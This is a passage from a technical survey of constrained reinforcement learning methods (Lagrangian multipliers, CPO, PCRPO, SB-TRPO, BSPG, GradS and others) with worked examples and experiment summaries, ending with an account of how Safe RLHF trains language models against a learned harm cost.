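The opposite failure is a policy that stays well within the limit but doesn't do the task, like the robot that stands still under a large λ. Early in training, standing still scores higher than most attempts at the task, because a clumsy attempt incurs cost before it gains much reward. A large correction can also overshoot. *CSPO* (2026) illustrates this on a toy problem and scales the correction by the length of the cost gradient, so the policy loses less reward as it returns to the limit.

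When the cost limit is positive, the dual update counteracts this failure. At a cost of 0, a limit of 25 and a learning rate of 0.035, plain gradient ascent lowers λ by 0.875 per update, so λ falls from 17.5 to zero in 20 updates. Reward then dominates the policy gradient again, and the policy can recover if it still explores enough to find the goal.

Recovery is harder when several constraints apply at once. Roy and colleagues asked an agent to reach a goal while obeying rules such as keeping a marker in view and staying out of lava. The agent still solved the task under any one of five rules, but under all five it learned a feasible policy that failed the task completely. It could hardly leave that policy without breaking a rule.

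Fixed weights did no better on a similar task. In a grid search with two rules, only two of 49 weight combinations gave a feasible policy that also performed well, and with three rules, none of 343 did.

They added a constraint that the agent must reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. This constraint had its own multiplier, which rose as long as the agent kept failing, and the final policy obeyed all five rules and reached the goal. The agent learned even faster when this multiplier also set a minimum weight for the ordinary reward, which gives feedback at every step. However, the designer has to know a realistic success rate, because the problem becomes infeasible if no policy can reach the goal that often within the other limits.

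### When an early taste for reward is hard to undo

λ usually starts near zero, so the policy first learns as if cost didn't matter. Raising λ later may not undo this, because the policy may no longer try the safe alternative. Suppose it takes a safe route with probability q and a route through a hazard otherwise, and one parameter sets q through an S-shaped function. The cost gradient is proportional to q(1 − q), so it is 25 times smaller at q = 0.01 than at q = 0.5. With plain gradient steps on cost alone, getting back to 0.5 takes about eight times as many updates from 0.01 as from 0.1. And at q = 0.01, most batches of 20 episodes contain no example of the safe route at all.

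The policy may also have settled in a local minimum of the cost. A robot that has learned to clip the near edge of a field of hazards may have to pass through the middle of the field to find the clear side. Every small change to the policy then raises the cost, and a larger λ only penalizes that increase more heavily. The convergence proof by Tessler and colleagues assumes that this case does not occur.

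A designer can test whether the early phase caused the failure by starting two runs that minimize only cost, one from the stuck policy and one from a fresh network. If only the fresh network reaches the limit, the next full run should start with a higher λ or a stronger entropy bonus. However, a policy that starts too cautiously may never learn the task.

There is little evidence on how common this trap is. In tests by Spoor and colleagues, policies trained with gradient ascent on λ returned towards the cost limit after an early reward-seeking phase, so this phase can be harmless on navigation tasks with a limit of 25.

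### A cost limit of zero

If a single violation is a catastrophe, the natural cost limit is zero. No policy can be strictly below that limit, so Slater's condition fails. The plain dual update also never lowers λ at this limit. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the policy's gradient grows in proportion to λ, which makes training unstable. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the growth, but reward still loses its influence. A PID update can lower λ somewhat because its proportional term shrinks along with the cost, but its integral term never falls.

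In principle, λ does not have to fall, because in a problem with finitely many states and a feasible policy, every λ above some threshold makes the best zero-cost policy optimal. But the task is difficult to learn at such values. Wagner and colleagues describe the results as very sensitive to the starting point, with small multipliers permitting unsafe behaviour and large ones causing lasting overcaution.

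Zhang and colleagues use no multiplier. They set a target for task performance and train the policy to minimise the larger of the constraint violation and the shortfall from the target. A separate one-dimensional search finds the most demanding target that still allows safety. The target is an additive term, so the gradient doesn't grow with it. Training was stable on all eight simulated multi-agent tasks with one set of hyperparameters. The policies were as safe as the most conservative baselines and performed as well as the least safe ones.

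### How SB-TRPO works

SB-TRPO, published in December 2025, also aims at zero cost. It builds on TRPO, which limits how far each update may change the policy's action probabilities. Wagner and colleagues find the largest cut in cost that this limit allows, then look for the highest reward among policies within the limit that achieve at least a fraction β of that cut. They set β to 0.75.

At β = 1 the rule reduces to CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which ignores reward until it can reach a feasible policy. A small example shows the risk. A robot can enter a corridor that contains a reward, where careless driving may cause a collision and careful driving never does. The robot can lower the cost by driving more carefully or by entering less often. CPO always does some of both and never makes entering more likely. If the untrained robot enters 10 per cent of the time, CPO can never earn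 more than a tenth of the best safe reward. With β below 1, the update can use more of its allowed change to make the driving careful.

For problems with finitely many states and exact updates, the cost provably converges to the lowest achievable value, even if that value is above zero. With β below 1, the reward also converges to the best value possible at that cost.

The practical version computes one TRPO step for reward and one for cost, then averages them with just enough weight on the cost step to make the required cut in cost. This can reduce reward unnecessarily. Take g_r = (1, 2) and g_c = (2, 0) from the earlier example, and let each step have length 1. The largest possible cut in cost is 2, so β = 0.75 requires a cut of 1.5. The best step of length 1 that makes this cut is (−0.75, 0.66), which raises reward by 0.57. The averaged step is (−0.75, 0.15), which lowers reward by 0.44.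 This averaged step points in the same direction as a Lagrangian step with λ = 5.4, well above the window of 0.5 to 2.5.

Wagner and colleagues use the average because the exact solution is numerically fragile. Their guarantee that a small enough step doesn't lower reward applies only when the cost step doesn't reduce reward, that is, when the gradients don't conflict.

### Results at a limit of zero

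The experiments covered five navigation tasks at the hardest level and two speed-limited tasks, all from Safety-Gymnasium. Each run lasted 20 million steps, with five seeds per method. Wagner and colleagues report average return, average cost, the safety probability (the share of episodes without any violation) and the safe reward (the average return, counting the return as zero for any episode with a violation). The table shows some of the results for Point Goal at level 2, a harder version of PointGoal1.

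| Method | Return | Cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 1.3 | 0.47 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| PPO with a PID update | −2.3 | 17 | −1.8 | 0.81 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 0.86 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 0.34 |

FOCOPS solves nearly the same update problem as CPO with a simpler procedure. No method met the limit on this task, and nearly every method with a higher safety probability than SB-TRPO earned little or no reward. A negative return means the robot tended to end up farther from its goals.

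PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a PID update ended with an average cost above zero on all seven tasks, although the PID version's cost was below 0.1 on the two speed-limited tasks. On four tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost would have exceeded even a limit of 25. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.035, λ could have reached about 35 by the end of those runs, so too small a λ probably doesn't explain the failures. Wagner and colleagues suspect sparse costs and gradient noise, which affect every method. When the cost is positive only on contact, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets no signal that it came close.

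Lagrangian runs also end over positive limits, though less universally, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

SB-TRPO did best on Car Circle, where a car earns reward for circling quickly within boundaries. Its safety probability, the share of episodes completed without a violation, was 0.99, compared with 0.86 for PPO-Lagrangian, and both had a safe reward of 7.5. On Hopper Velocity, FOCOPS matched SB-TRPO's safety probability of 1.0 and had a higher safe reward, 970 against 860, although both rewards varied by more than 300 between seeds. The baselines used their library's default settings except for the cost limit, whereas SB-TRPO's β was chosen after a small search. Varying β from 0.6 to 0.9 produced a nearly linear trade-off between reward and safety.

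### Relaxing the limit to 15

An obvious response to an unreachable limit is to loosen it. Wagner and colleagues retrained four baselines with a cost limit of 15. RCPO, by Tessler and colleagues, also uses a multiplier, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO. Each cell gives the safe reward, then the safety probability.

| Method | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 0 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 15 |
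|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09, 0.79 | −0.18, 0.82 | 1.3, 0.33 | 0, 0 |
| RCPO | −0.01, 0.85 | 1.0, 0.71 | 7.0, 0.67 | 0, 0 |
| CPO | −1.3, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.69 | −3.8, 0.99 | 0.001, 0.001 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2, 0.88 | 1.2, 0.66 | −18, 0.97 | 0.05, 0.01 |

On Swimmer Velocity, nearly every episode now contained a violation. The looser limit allows this, because a policy that breaks the speed limit for 15 steps in every episode satisfies it exactly. On Point Goal, the looser limit led three of the four methods to attempt the task. RCPO and C-TRPO came fairly close to SB-TRPO's safe reward of 1.6, with similar safety probabilities. Wagner and colleagues conclude that a positive limit is a poor substitute for a zero-cost goal. Their results support this strongly for the easy tasks but only weakly for Point Goal.

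They also estimate how much an agent must violate the constraint in order to learn. The estimated cost is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the speed-limited and circle tasks, so a single relaxed limit can't suit them all.

### Angles between the updates and the gradients

Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each policy update and the reward gradient to see why CPO and C-TRPO earned so little reward. On Car Circle, the CPO and C-TRPO updates were mostly at about 90 degrees or more, so they left reward unchanged or reduced it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees. Their angles to the negative cost gradient were sometimes larger than those of CPO and C-TRPO but stayed well below 75 degrees. The typical SB-TRPO update therefore raised reward and lowered cost, to first order.

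These angles don't determine whether g_r and g_c conflict. If an update is 70 degrees from g_r and 75 degrees from −g_c, the angle between g_r and g_c can be anywhere from 35 to 175 degrees. The measurements also exclude Lagrangian methods, so they can't show whether conflict caused PPO-Lagrangian's failures on these tasks.

### Putting a price on relaxing the limit

When some violation is tolerable but the designer doesn't know which limit is attainable, training can choose the limit itself. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, introduced this approach for supervised learning, and Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to CMDPs. The designer sets a price h(u) for loosening the limit by u, and training maximises J_R − h(u) subject to J_C ≤ d + u. Alongside the usual policy step, each iteration makes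 two updates:

u ← max(0, u + η_u (λ − h′(u)))

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d − u))

Here h′(u) is the rate at which the penalty for relaxing the limit grows with u, and η_u is the step size for u. The limit loosens while λ is above h′(u) and tightens while λ is below it. At the solution, λ equals h′(u) if u is positive, so λ stays finite even if the original limit cannot be met.

Suppose the limit is 25, no policy has a cost below 30, and at a cost of c, reward rises by 10/(c − 30) per extra unit of cost. This rate grows without bound near 30, as in the examples that Hounie and colleagues draw for nearly infeasible limits. If relaxing the limit by u adds a penalty of h(u) = 0.1u², the penalty rises at a rate of 0.2u. The two rates match at a cost of 35, where u is 10 and λ is 2. Making the penalty ten times as large lowers the cost to 30.9 and raises λ to about 12.

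With a quadratic penalty on violations, as with quadratic regularisation of λ, the policy ends slightly over the limit even when the limit is attainable. A linear penalty avoids this if it is large enough. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), which concerns predictive control of vehicles, states that the controller satisfies its constraints whenever possible if the penalty per unit of violation exceeds their multipliers. In a Lagrangian run, capping λ has the same effect as a linear penalty with a slope equal to the cap. If the cap is above the correct multiplier, the policy stays within an attainable limit, and λ stays bounded when the limit is unattainable.

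Ding and colleagues tested relaxation on a larger version of the monitoring problem, in which a robot divides its time among three areas. They made the requirements for two areas infeasible and put a quadratic penalty on relaxing them. Without relaxation, the policy never visited the area that earned the reward, but with relaxation it covered all three and earned more. They prove that the last policy from an optimistic version of the method converges, but only for policies that store separate action probabilities for each state. They leave neural networks and learning from sampled episodes to future work.

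Another option is to define the constraint so that the system can meet it. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) concerns systems whose actuator limits change over time. Its constraint requires each action to reduce a measure of the system's error by a fixed fraction. When the actuator limits make that impossible, the constraint only requires the measure to be within a small margin of the lowest achievable value. Computing that value requires a model of how the system responds to actions, which an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian or SAC-Lagrangian run doesn't have.

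## Changing the update direction from the gradients themselves

PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian adjust λ in response to cost, without using the angle between the reward gradient g_r and the cost gradient g_c. Other methods compute g_r and g_c separately at every update and build the step from them. With one constraint, nearly all of these methods produce a step a·g_r − b·g_c with a positive a. This is the Lagrangian direction g_r − λ g_c with λ = b/a, so they differ from Lagrangian training mainly in how they choose λ, although papers often present them as a way to avoid the multiplier.

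The choice matters most when the gradients conflict strongly. In the running example, with g_r = (2, 1), g_c = (2, 0) and inner product p = 4, the useful range of λ is only 1 to 1.25.

### CPO and CRPO

CPO dates from 2017. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a method that approximates the constraint by a straight line within a trust region, the set of policies close to the current one. CPO looks for the step Δ that maximises g_r · Δ while keeping the predicted cost, J_C + g_c · Δ, within d. If a plain reward step meets that condition, CPO takes it, which corresponds to λ = 0. For a policy exactly at the limit with conflicting gradients, the best step follows the tangential reward gradient,

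g_r − (p/|g_c|²) g_c

In the example this is (0, 1), the Lagrangian step with λ = 1.

Suppose the policy is 0.1 over the limit and the step length can be at most 0.1, using ordinary distance instead of CPO's KL-based measure. To return to the limit, the first parameter must change by −0.05, which leaves a change of up to 0.087 for the second. The resulting step corresponds to λ = 1.29 and lowers reward slightly. If the policy is more than 0.2 over the limit, no allowed step reaches the limit, and CPO only lowers cost.

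CRPO, from 2021, uses a simpler rule, stepping along g_r when the cost is within the limit and along −g_c when the cost is over it. Gu and colleagues point out that this can make training switch back and forth near the limit. In the example, a reward step moves the first parameter by 2 and the next cost step moves it back by 2, so only the progress on the second parameter lasts.

Averaged over many updates that keep the cost level, switching still gives the same multiplier that CPO uses at the limit. If a share q of the updates lowers cost, the cost stays level when (1 − q)p = q|g_c|², and the average direction then has λ = q/(1 − q) = p/|g_c|².

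### Two-way projection in PCRPO

PCRPO (projection constraint-rectified policy optimisation), by Gu and colleagues, replaces the sharp switch with a band around the limit. Above the band the method only lowers cost, and below it the method only raises reward. Inside the band, if the gradients conflict, PCRPO removes from each objective's step the part that would harm the other and then averages the results. With g_c pointing towards higher cost, the step is

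½ [ g_r − (p/|g_c|²) g_c ] + ½ [ −g_c + (p/|g_r|²) g_r ]

Collecting the terms gives a Lagrangian step with

λ = (1 + p/|g_c|²) / (1 + p/|g_r|²)

In the example, λ is 2/1.8, or about 1.11, and the step is (−0.2, 0.9). Per unit of step size, this step raises reward by 0.5 and lowers cost by 0.4. Whenever the gradients conflict without being parallel, this λ falls in the range that improves both objectives. If the gradients don't conflict, PCRPO averages the two steps without projecting them, which corresponds to λ = 1.

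If g_r and g_c have the same length, the projected step also has λ = 1 and points in the same direction as the plain average. It is longer by a factor of 1 plus the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so a higher learning rate would have the same effect. The projection changes the direction only when the lengths differ. If the reward gradient is ten times as long as the cost gradient and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the useful multipliers run from 5 to 20. The plain average, with λ = 1, raises cost, while the projection gives λ = 5.7 and lowers it.

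Both improvements shrink with the square of the sine of the angle. Before averaging, the reward improvement is a fifth of |g_r|² at 27 degrees and only 3 per cent at 10 degrees. This is desirable at a binding optimum, where the policy should stop. But the gradients can also become parallel at another cost inside the band. If the limit is 25 and the band extends to 45, a policy with a cost of 40 and parallel gradients stays at 40. Gu and colleagues' guarantee of steady improvement and convergence does not cover exactly parallel gradients.

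Narrowing the band over time addresses this. On a walking task, Gu and colleagues started with a band of 20 on each side and gradually shrank it to zero. The cost converged to the limit, and the reward stayed good.

Two-way projection can also make a policy safer than the designer asked for, because inside the band it keeps lowering cost even when the policy already meets the limit. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for agents that must reach a target without entering unsafe areas while keeping a running cost low. They required a success probability of 0.5, and their policies reached the target in 78 to 94 per cent of runs on four tasks. They say the projection typically pushes the probability past the threshold because each update improves both objectives. The extra success may have raised the running cost.

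ESPO, the method in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024), also lets costs exceed the limit by a small margin. Once a policy is within that margin, the theory guarantees that it stays there and that every update aims at least partly to increase reward. In the experiments, 99.4 per cent of ESPO's updates in this region aimed to increase reward, compared with 35.6 per cent for CRPO. This gap overstates the difference in progress because an ESPO update counts even if it also aims partly to lower cost.

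ESPO also uses gradient conflict to decide how many samples to collect. This makes sense because the combined gradient is hardest to estimate when its two parts nearly cancel. The paper proves that ESPO needs fewer samples than the same algorithm without this adjustment.

### Is a longer step a better step?

Gu and colleagues justify the projection by arguing that, when the gradients conflict, the projected average is at least as long as the plain average and therefore loses less of the gradient.

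The claim about length isn't true in general. With g_r = (5, 8.66) and g_c = (1, 0), the case above in which the reward gradient is ten times as long as the cost gradient, the plain average has length 4.77 and the projected average 4.56. The shorter, projected step lowers cost by 0.375 per unit of step size, whereas the plain average raises it by 2.

Gu and colleagues use the same argument against one-way projection, a technique from multi-task learning that adjusts only one of the two gradients. In the running example, adjusting only the cost step gives an average of (0.8, 0.9). Its length is 1.20, compared with 0.92 for two-way projection, but it raises cost by 1.6. Their better objection is that the result of one-way projection can still conflict with the cost objective, as it does here. In their test on a humanoid that has to stand up, two-way projection did better on both reward and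 safety.

The update direction's length is also easy to change without projection. PCRPO limits how much each update can change the policy, so a longer direction doesn't necessarily produce a larger update. The important quantity is the ratio of the two weights, λ.

### KFCPO and CAPO

*KFCPO* uses one-way projection with weights that depend on the cost. The weight on cost, w_c, rises along an S-shaped curve as the policy approaches the limit, and the weight on reward is w_r = 1 − w_c. Under conflict, the method removes the part of the cost step that would lower reward and leaves the reward step whole. Ignoring the difference between ordinary and natural gradients, the equivalent multiplier is

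λ = 1 / (w_r/w_c + p/|g_r|²)

In the example, equal weights give λ = 0.56, so cost rises. Cost falls only when w_c exceeds 0.83. No matter how large w_c becomes, λ never exceeds |g_r|²/p (1.25 here), so no step reduces reward. This is a drawback for a policy over the limit that can only become feasible by accepting less reward. If the gradients are parallel, the projected cost step vanishes and the remaining reward step raises cost. The paper argues that the remaining conflict stays small near the limit because w_r is small there. A small w_r slows the rise in cost but doesn't reverse it.

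Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, try to stop reward steps from raising cost without using the cost gradient as a direction. If the policy is over the limit, CAPO steps along −g_c. Otherwise it predicts the change in cost from a full reward step as

p + ½ g_r · H g_r

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. If the prediction is positive, CAPO multiplies g_r by −2p/(g_r · H g_r), capped at 1, with the aim of making the predicted change zero.

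This rule fails when p is positive. If the curvature term g_r · H g_r is also positive, the factor is negative and the policy moves against the reward gradient. With p = 4 and a curvature term of 2, the step is −4g_r. If the curvature term is negative, the uncapped factor exceeds 1, so the cap leaves the step unchanged and the cost still rises. The rule shortens the step as intended only when the curvature is large and p is negative, meaning the gradients don't conflict.

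### Adding the distance from the limit

Two policies can have the same gradients and very different costs. Fan and colleagues therefore argue that the angle alone can't tell an algorithm how much of the cost allowance is left. Their Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), published in August 2026, adds the distance from the limit to the tangential reward gradient:

g_r − (p/|g_c|²) g_c − κ (J_C − d) g_c/|g_c|

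The constant κ sets how strongly the last term pulls the policy towards the limit. Collecting the terms in g_c shows that this is a Lagrangian step with

λ = p/|g_c|² + κ (J_C − d)/|g_c|

In the example with κ = 0.1, λ is 1 when the cost is at the limit, 1.25 when it is 5 over, and 0.75 when it is 5 under.

In the one-variable oscillator, where x is the excess cost, p/|g_c|² is always 1, which is the correct multiplier. Then λ = 1 + κx, so x changes at the rate −κx, and the cost returns to the limit without oscillating as it does under the plain dual update.

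Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitably shrinking steps, the cost converges to the cost limit from either side. With a fixed number of updates T and a step size proportional to 1/√T, the expected squared distance from the limit is at most of order 1/√T. Halving the distance can therefore take 16 times as many updates. The proof assumes that the length of the cost gradient never falls below some positive constant, which rules out a policy stuck at a local minimum of the cost.

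BSPG also pulls policies that are under the limit up towards it, which can do harm. In the example, a policy 25 under the limit has λ = −0.25, so the step favours higher cost. If the best policy has a cost of 10 and the limit is 25, BSPG still steers towards 25. In PointGoal1, that would mean driving into hazards without gaining reward. The plain dual update avoids this by not letting λ fall below zero. A designer who uses BSPG therefore has to know that the constraint binds, or apply the same bound to λ.

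The practical version uses PPO and first scales both gradients to length 1, so the pull towards the cost limit doesn't depend on the units of reward, much as in the rescaled PID update. The method estimates J_C − d from a cost critic and the batch's discounted costs, so d must also be a limit on discounted cost.

The table compares the methods in the running example at the limit, and also describes what exact gradients would do if they became parallel.

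| Method | Equivalent λ | If the gradients are parallel |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1 | The cost moves to the limit |
| CRPO | 1 on average | The cost alternates around the limit |
| PCRPO | 1.11 | The policy stops anywhere in the band |
| KFCPO | 0.56 with equal weights | The cost keeps rising slowly |
| BSPG | 1 | The cost moves to the limit |

### Noisy projections and extra computation

All these multipliers depend on estimated gradients. Noise inflates the estimate of |g_c|², which makes p/|g_c|² too small. In the earlier example, where the noise has four times the squared length of the true gradient, the estimated |g_c|² is about 20 instead of 4. If g_r and g_c come from separate batches, the average estimate of p is still 4, so the ratio is about 0.2 instead of 1. The step then raises cost by about 3.2 per unit of step size, whereas a projection with exact gradients would keep cost constant.

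BSPG's distance term can compensate only while the policy stays over the limit. With κ = 0.1, raising λ from 0.2 to 1 would require a cost about 36 above the limit. A larger κ reduces this excess but makes λ more sensitive to noise in the cost. The accumulated term in an ordinary dual update leaves no such permanent excess. Adding an integral term to p/|g_c|² could combine the two approaches, but none of these papers tests that.

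PCRPO is instead vulnerable to noise. As the noise grows, both of its correction terms shrink and λ approaches 1, whatever the units of reward. Gu and colleagues also note that the weights depend on the same random sample as the gradients, which biases the combined step and can prevent convergence. They address this by training the critics long enough for the gradient noise to fade.

As with the logged angle, separate batches can correct the inflated length, and the projection should use the optimiser's metric.

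A method that uses both gradients needs two backward passes per minibatch instead of PPO-Lagrangian's one, and with N constraints it may need N + 1. Second-order methods add further computation, since CPO solves a system of equations involving the Fisher matrix and KFCPO keeps separate approximations of that matrix for reward and cost. If the simulator is slow, the extra passes may be a small part of the total training time.

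### Results with one constraint

In three of the papers, the Point robot must navigate to a goal among hazards. In the KFCPO experiments, CPO earned the most reward, but its average cost of 28.05 exceeded the limit. KFCPO's cost was 21.46, and it earned 50.2 per cent more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian and 125 per cent more than PPO-Lagrangian. The CAPO paper reports the same pattern on PointGoal1, where CPO earned more reward than CAPO throughout training, but its cost stayed above the limit of 25 even after training had stabilised.

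CPO's higher reward is weak evidence in its favour, because a policy that exceeds the safety limit can take shortcuts that a policy within it can't. The KFCPO paper attributes CPO's violations partly to approximation errors in its second-order calculation.

On PointGoal1, BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost closest to the limit, while the other two settled well below it. Fan and colleagues measure success partly by the absolute distance between cost and limit, so with a limit of 25, a cost of 30 scores the same as a cost of 20. They acknowledge that one task doesn't establish a general ranking. PI control can also hold the cost at the limit, so BSPG should be compared with a well-tuned Lagrangian method, which they don't do.

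KFCPO did well on three other tasks. With the Car robot and the same kind of goal, it got 10.3 per cent more reward than CUP, the best stable method that met the limit, and its cost was 16.07, compared with 22.29 for CUP. It was also the only method to stay within the limit on both button tasks, although all methods got little reward there. These runs used three random seeds and one million steps, a tenth as many steps as the fixed-weight runs by Spoor and colleagues. A short run puts Lagrangian methods that start with a low λ at a disadvantage. KFCPO also changes the second-order approximation and undoes updates that move the policy too far, so the results don't isolate the effect of the projection.

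PCRPO was compared with CRPO on two tasks, and with PPO-Lagrangian and two projection methods, PCPO and CUP, on two speed-limited tasks. On Hopper, PCRPO earned more reward than all three and stayed safe, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had difficulty meeting the limit. On Ant, PCRPO stayed safe and earned a comparable reward.

None of these four papers includes a PID multiplier among its baselines. Their results show that some gradient-based rules can beat plain or default Lagrangian training, but not whether those rules would also beat a multiplier with a proportional term chosen from the period of the oscillation.

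### Several constraints

With several constraints, the policy update follows g_r minus a weighted sum of cost gradients, each with its own multiplier, so one number can't describe the trade-off. Suppose a car has both a maximum and a minimum speed, with cost gradients of (2, 0) and (−2, 0). No small step lowers both costs. If both multipliers are 10, the two cost terms cancel and the update follows g_r alone, as if neither constraint existed. If two constraints limit nearly the same danger, their penalties add, so the total weight rises about twice as fast as the designer intended.

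Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address both cases with GradS, which modifies the constraint gradients in a Lagrangian method. It works in three steps:

1. Put the constraints in random order and keep the first.
2. Keep each later constraint only if the cosine between its gradient and every gradient already kept lies between a lower and an upper threshold. This drops constraints that nearly duplicate or strongly oppose one already kept.
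3. Pick one of the kept gradients at random, and multiply it by the share of constraints kept.

The table shows results for PPO-Lagrangian on the Point robot's goal task. The two-constraint version limits collisions and high speed, and the three-constraint version also limits low speed. "Worst cost" is the largest ratio of a cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means a violation. Each value is an average over five seeds, with 20 episodes per seed.

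| Gradient used | Reward, two constraints | Worst cost, two constraints | Reward, three constraints | Worst cost, three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all | 1.5 | 1.03 | 7.3 | 0.85 |
| One at random | 18.3 | 1.75 | 19.1 | 1.68 |
| Most violated | 6.8 | 1.39 | 1.4 | 1.19 |
| GradS | 16.7 | 0.84 | 18.1 | 1.04 |

GradS earned nearly as much reward as random choice, with much lower costs. Part of its reward advantage over the full sum may come from a lighter penalty, because at the same multipliers, random choice and scaling reduce the average weight of each kept constraint to 1/N. The lighter penalty can't explain why GradS was safer than plain random choice, which has the same average weight and drops no constraints. The results also vary. With three constraints, the standard deviation of GradS's worst cost was 0.81. On the Car robot's task with two constraints, random choice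 earned slightly more reward than GradS and had a lower cost (1.03 against 1.11).

Yao and colleagues name the extra computation as their method's limitation. Comparing every pair takes 3 cosines for three constraints and 45 for ten.

CoMOGA, by Kim and colleagues, handles several rewards as well as several constraints. It looks for the smallest step that gives every reward a required improvement and keeps every predicted cost within its limit. The user sets each required improvement as a fraction of what a full step on that reward alone would achieve. If the policy exceeds any limit, CoMOGA drops the rewards and solves for the constraints alone.

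The solution is again a weighted sum of gradients, with weights found by solving the small problem again at every update. With one reward and one constraint, a policy at the limit in the running example moves along (0, 1), as it does with CPO. With more gradients, the calculation sets all the weights together, which separate dual updates can't do because each responds only to its own cost.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA with five seeds on two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow speed commands and save energy under three constraints. They also used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. CoMOGA met every constraint and covered the widest range of good trade-offs between the rewards. On the legged robots, replacing its constraint handling with Lagrange multipliers made safety unstable. Replacing its treatment of the rewards with a fixed weighted sum kept the robots safe but gave worse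 trade-offs, which is evidence that avoiding conflict between rewards helps, separately from how constraints are enforced. However, because CoMOGA does not allow an update to lower any reward, its policies may cover only a narrow part of the possible trade-offs.

### Resolving conflict during exploration

Constrained optimistic exploration, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, changes which data an off-policy agent collects, whereas the methods so far change how a policy learns from its data. Their algorithm, COX-Q, uses gradients with respect to the action instead of θ to shift the policy's average action in a direction that is promising according to the critics' estimates.

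In states where the predicted cost is within the limit, the shift follows the reward gradient. In other states, it starts from g_r − λ g_c. If that direction would lower predicted reward or raise predicted cost, COX-Q replaces it with the closest direction that does neither. When the gradients conflict, this gives the same direction as clipping λ to the useful window. With the running example's numbers as action gradients, a λ of 0.5 becomes 1 and a λ of 2 becomes 1.25.

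This goes beyond choosing one multiplier per update, because the window differs from state to state. A λ that needs no change near one hazard can be too high near another. COX-Q also shortens any shift that would push the predicted cost over the limit, and adjusts the maximum shift using recent measured costs. All this depends on the cost critic, which is often unreliable early in training.

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with on-policy and off-policy methods, some of which used PID multipliers, on four speed-limited and five navigation tasks with ten seeds. On the speed-limited tasks, COX-Q kept the safety cost during data collection near or below the budget. On the navigation tasks, its returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods, but resolving gradient conflicts contributed little. Conflicts occurred in fewer than 10 per cent of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2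 per cent on PointPush1. Versions without the new exploration rule performed about as well on the navigation tasks, so most of the gain in return came from better critics.

Conflict was more common in a driving simulator, where the cost limit was close to zero. The table gives totals across three scenarios (overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction). Each method had one training run of 512,000 steps per scenario and then 2,000 test episodes. ORAC also explores optimistically but doesn't limit the cost of doing so.

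| Method | Collisions in tests | Timeouts in tests | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID update | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

The comparison with ORAC is the most informative because Li and colleagues gave it the same kind of critics as COX-Q, to focus the comparison on exploration. COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC and almost no timeouts, with a similar number of collisions. The large gap between COX-Q and PPO with a PID update is weaker evidence about the multiplier, because an on-policy method like PPO learns more slowly from the same number of steps. Each method was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

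## Lagrangian safety training of language models

Training a language model involves a trade-off much like the robot's, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The prompt is the starting state, and one response is an episode.

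The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model that scores harm and trained the language model on both scores with PPO-Lagrangian.

### How Safe RLHF works

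Annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so a harmful response should score above zero and a harmless one below. The labels are needed because rankings alone determine only the differences between scores, and the dual update depends on where zero is.

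Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses instead. The limit d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Their dual update changes the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (J_C − d)

This keeps λ positive, but how fast λ changes depends heavily on its current value. With α = 0.04 and a steady excess of 2, λ takes about 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, and only 13 more to pass 16. The rule also adds no damping. In the one-variable oscillator, where x is the excess cost, the quantity αx²/2 + ln λ + 1/λ stays constant, so the oscillations persist. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also take images as input.

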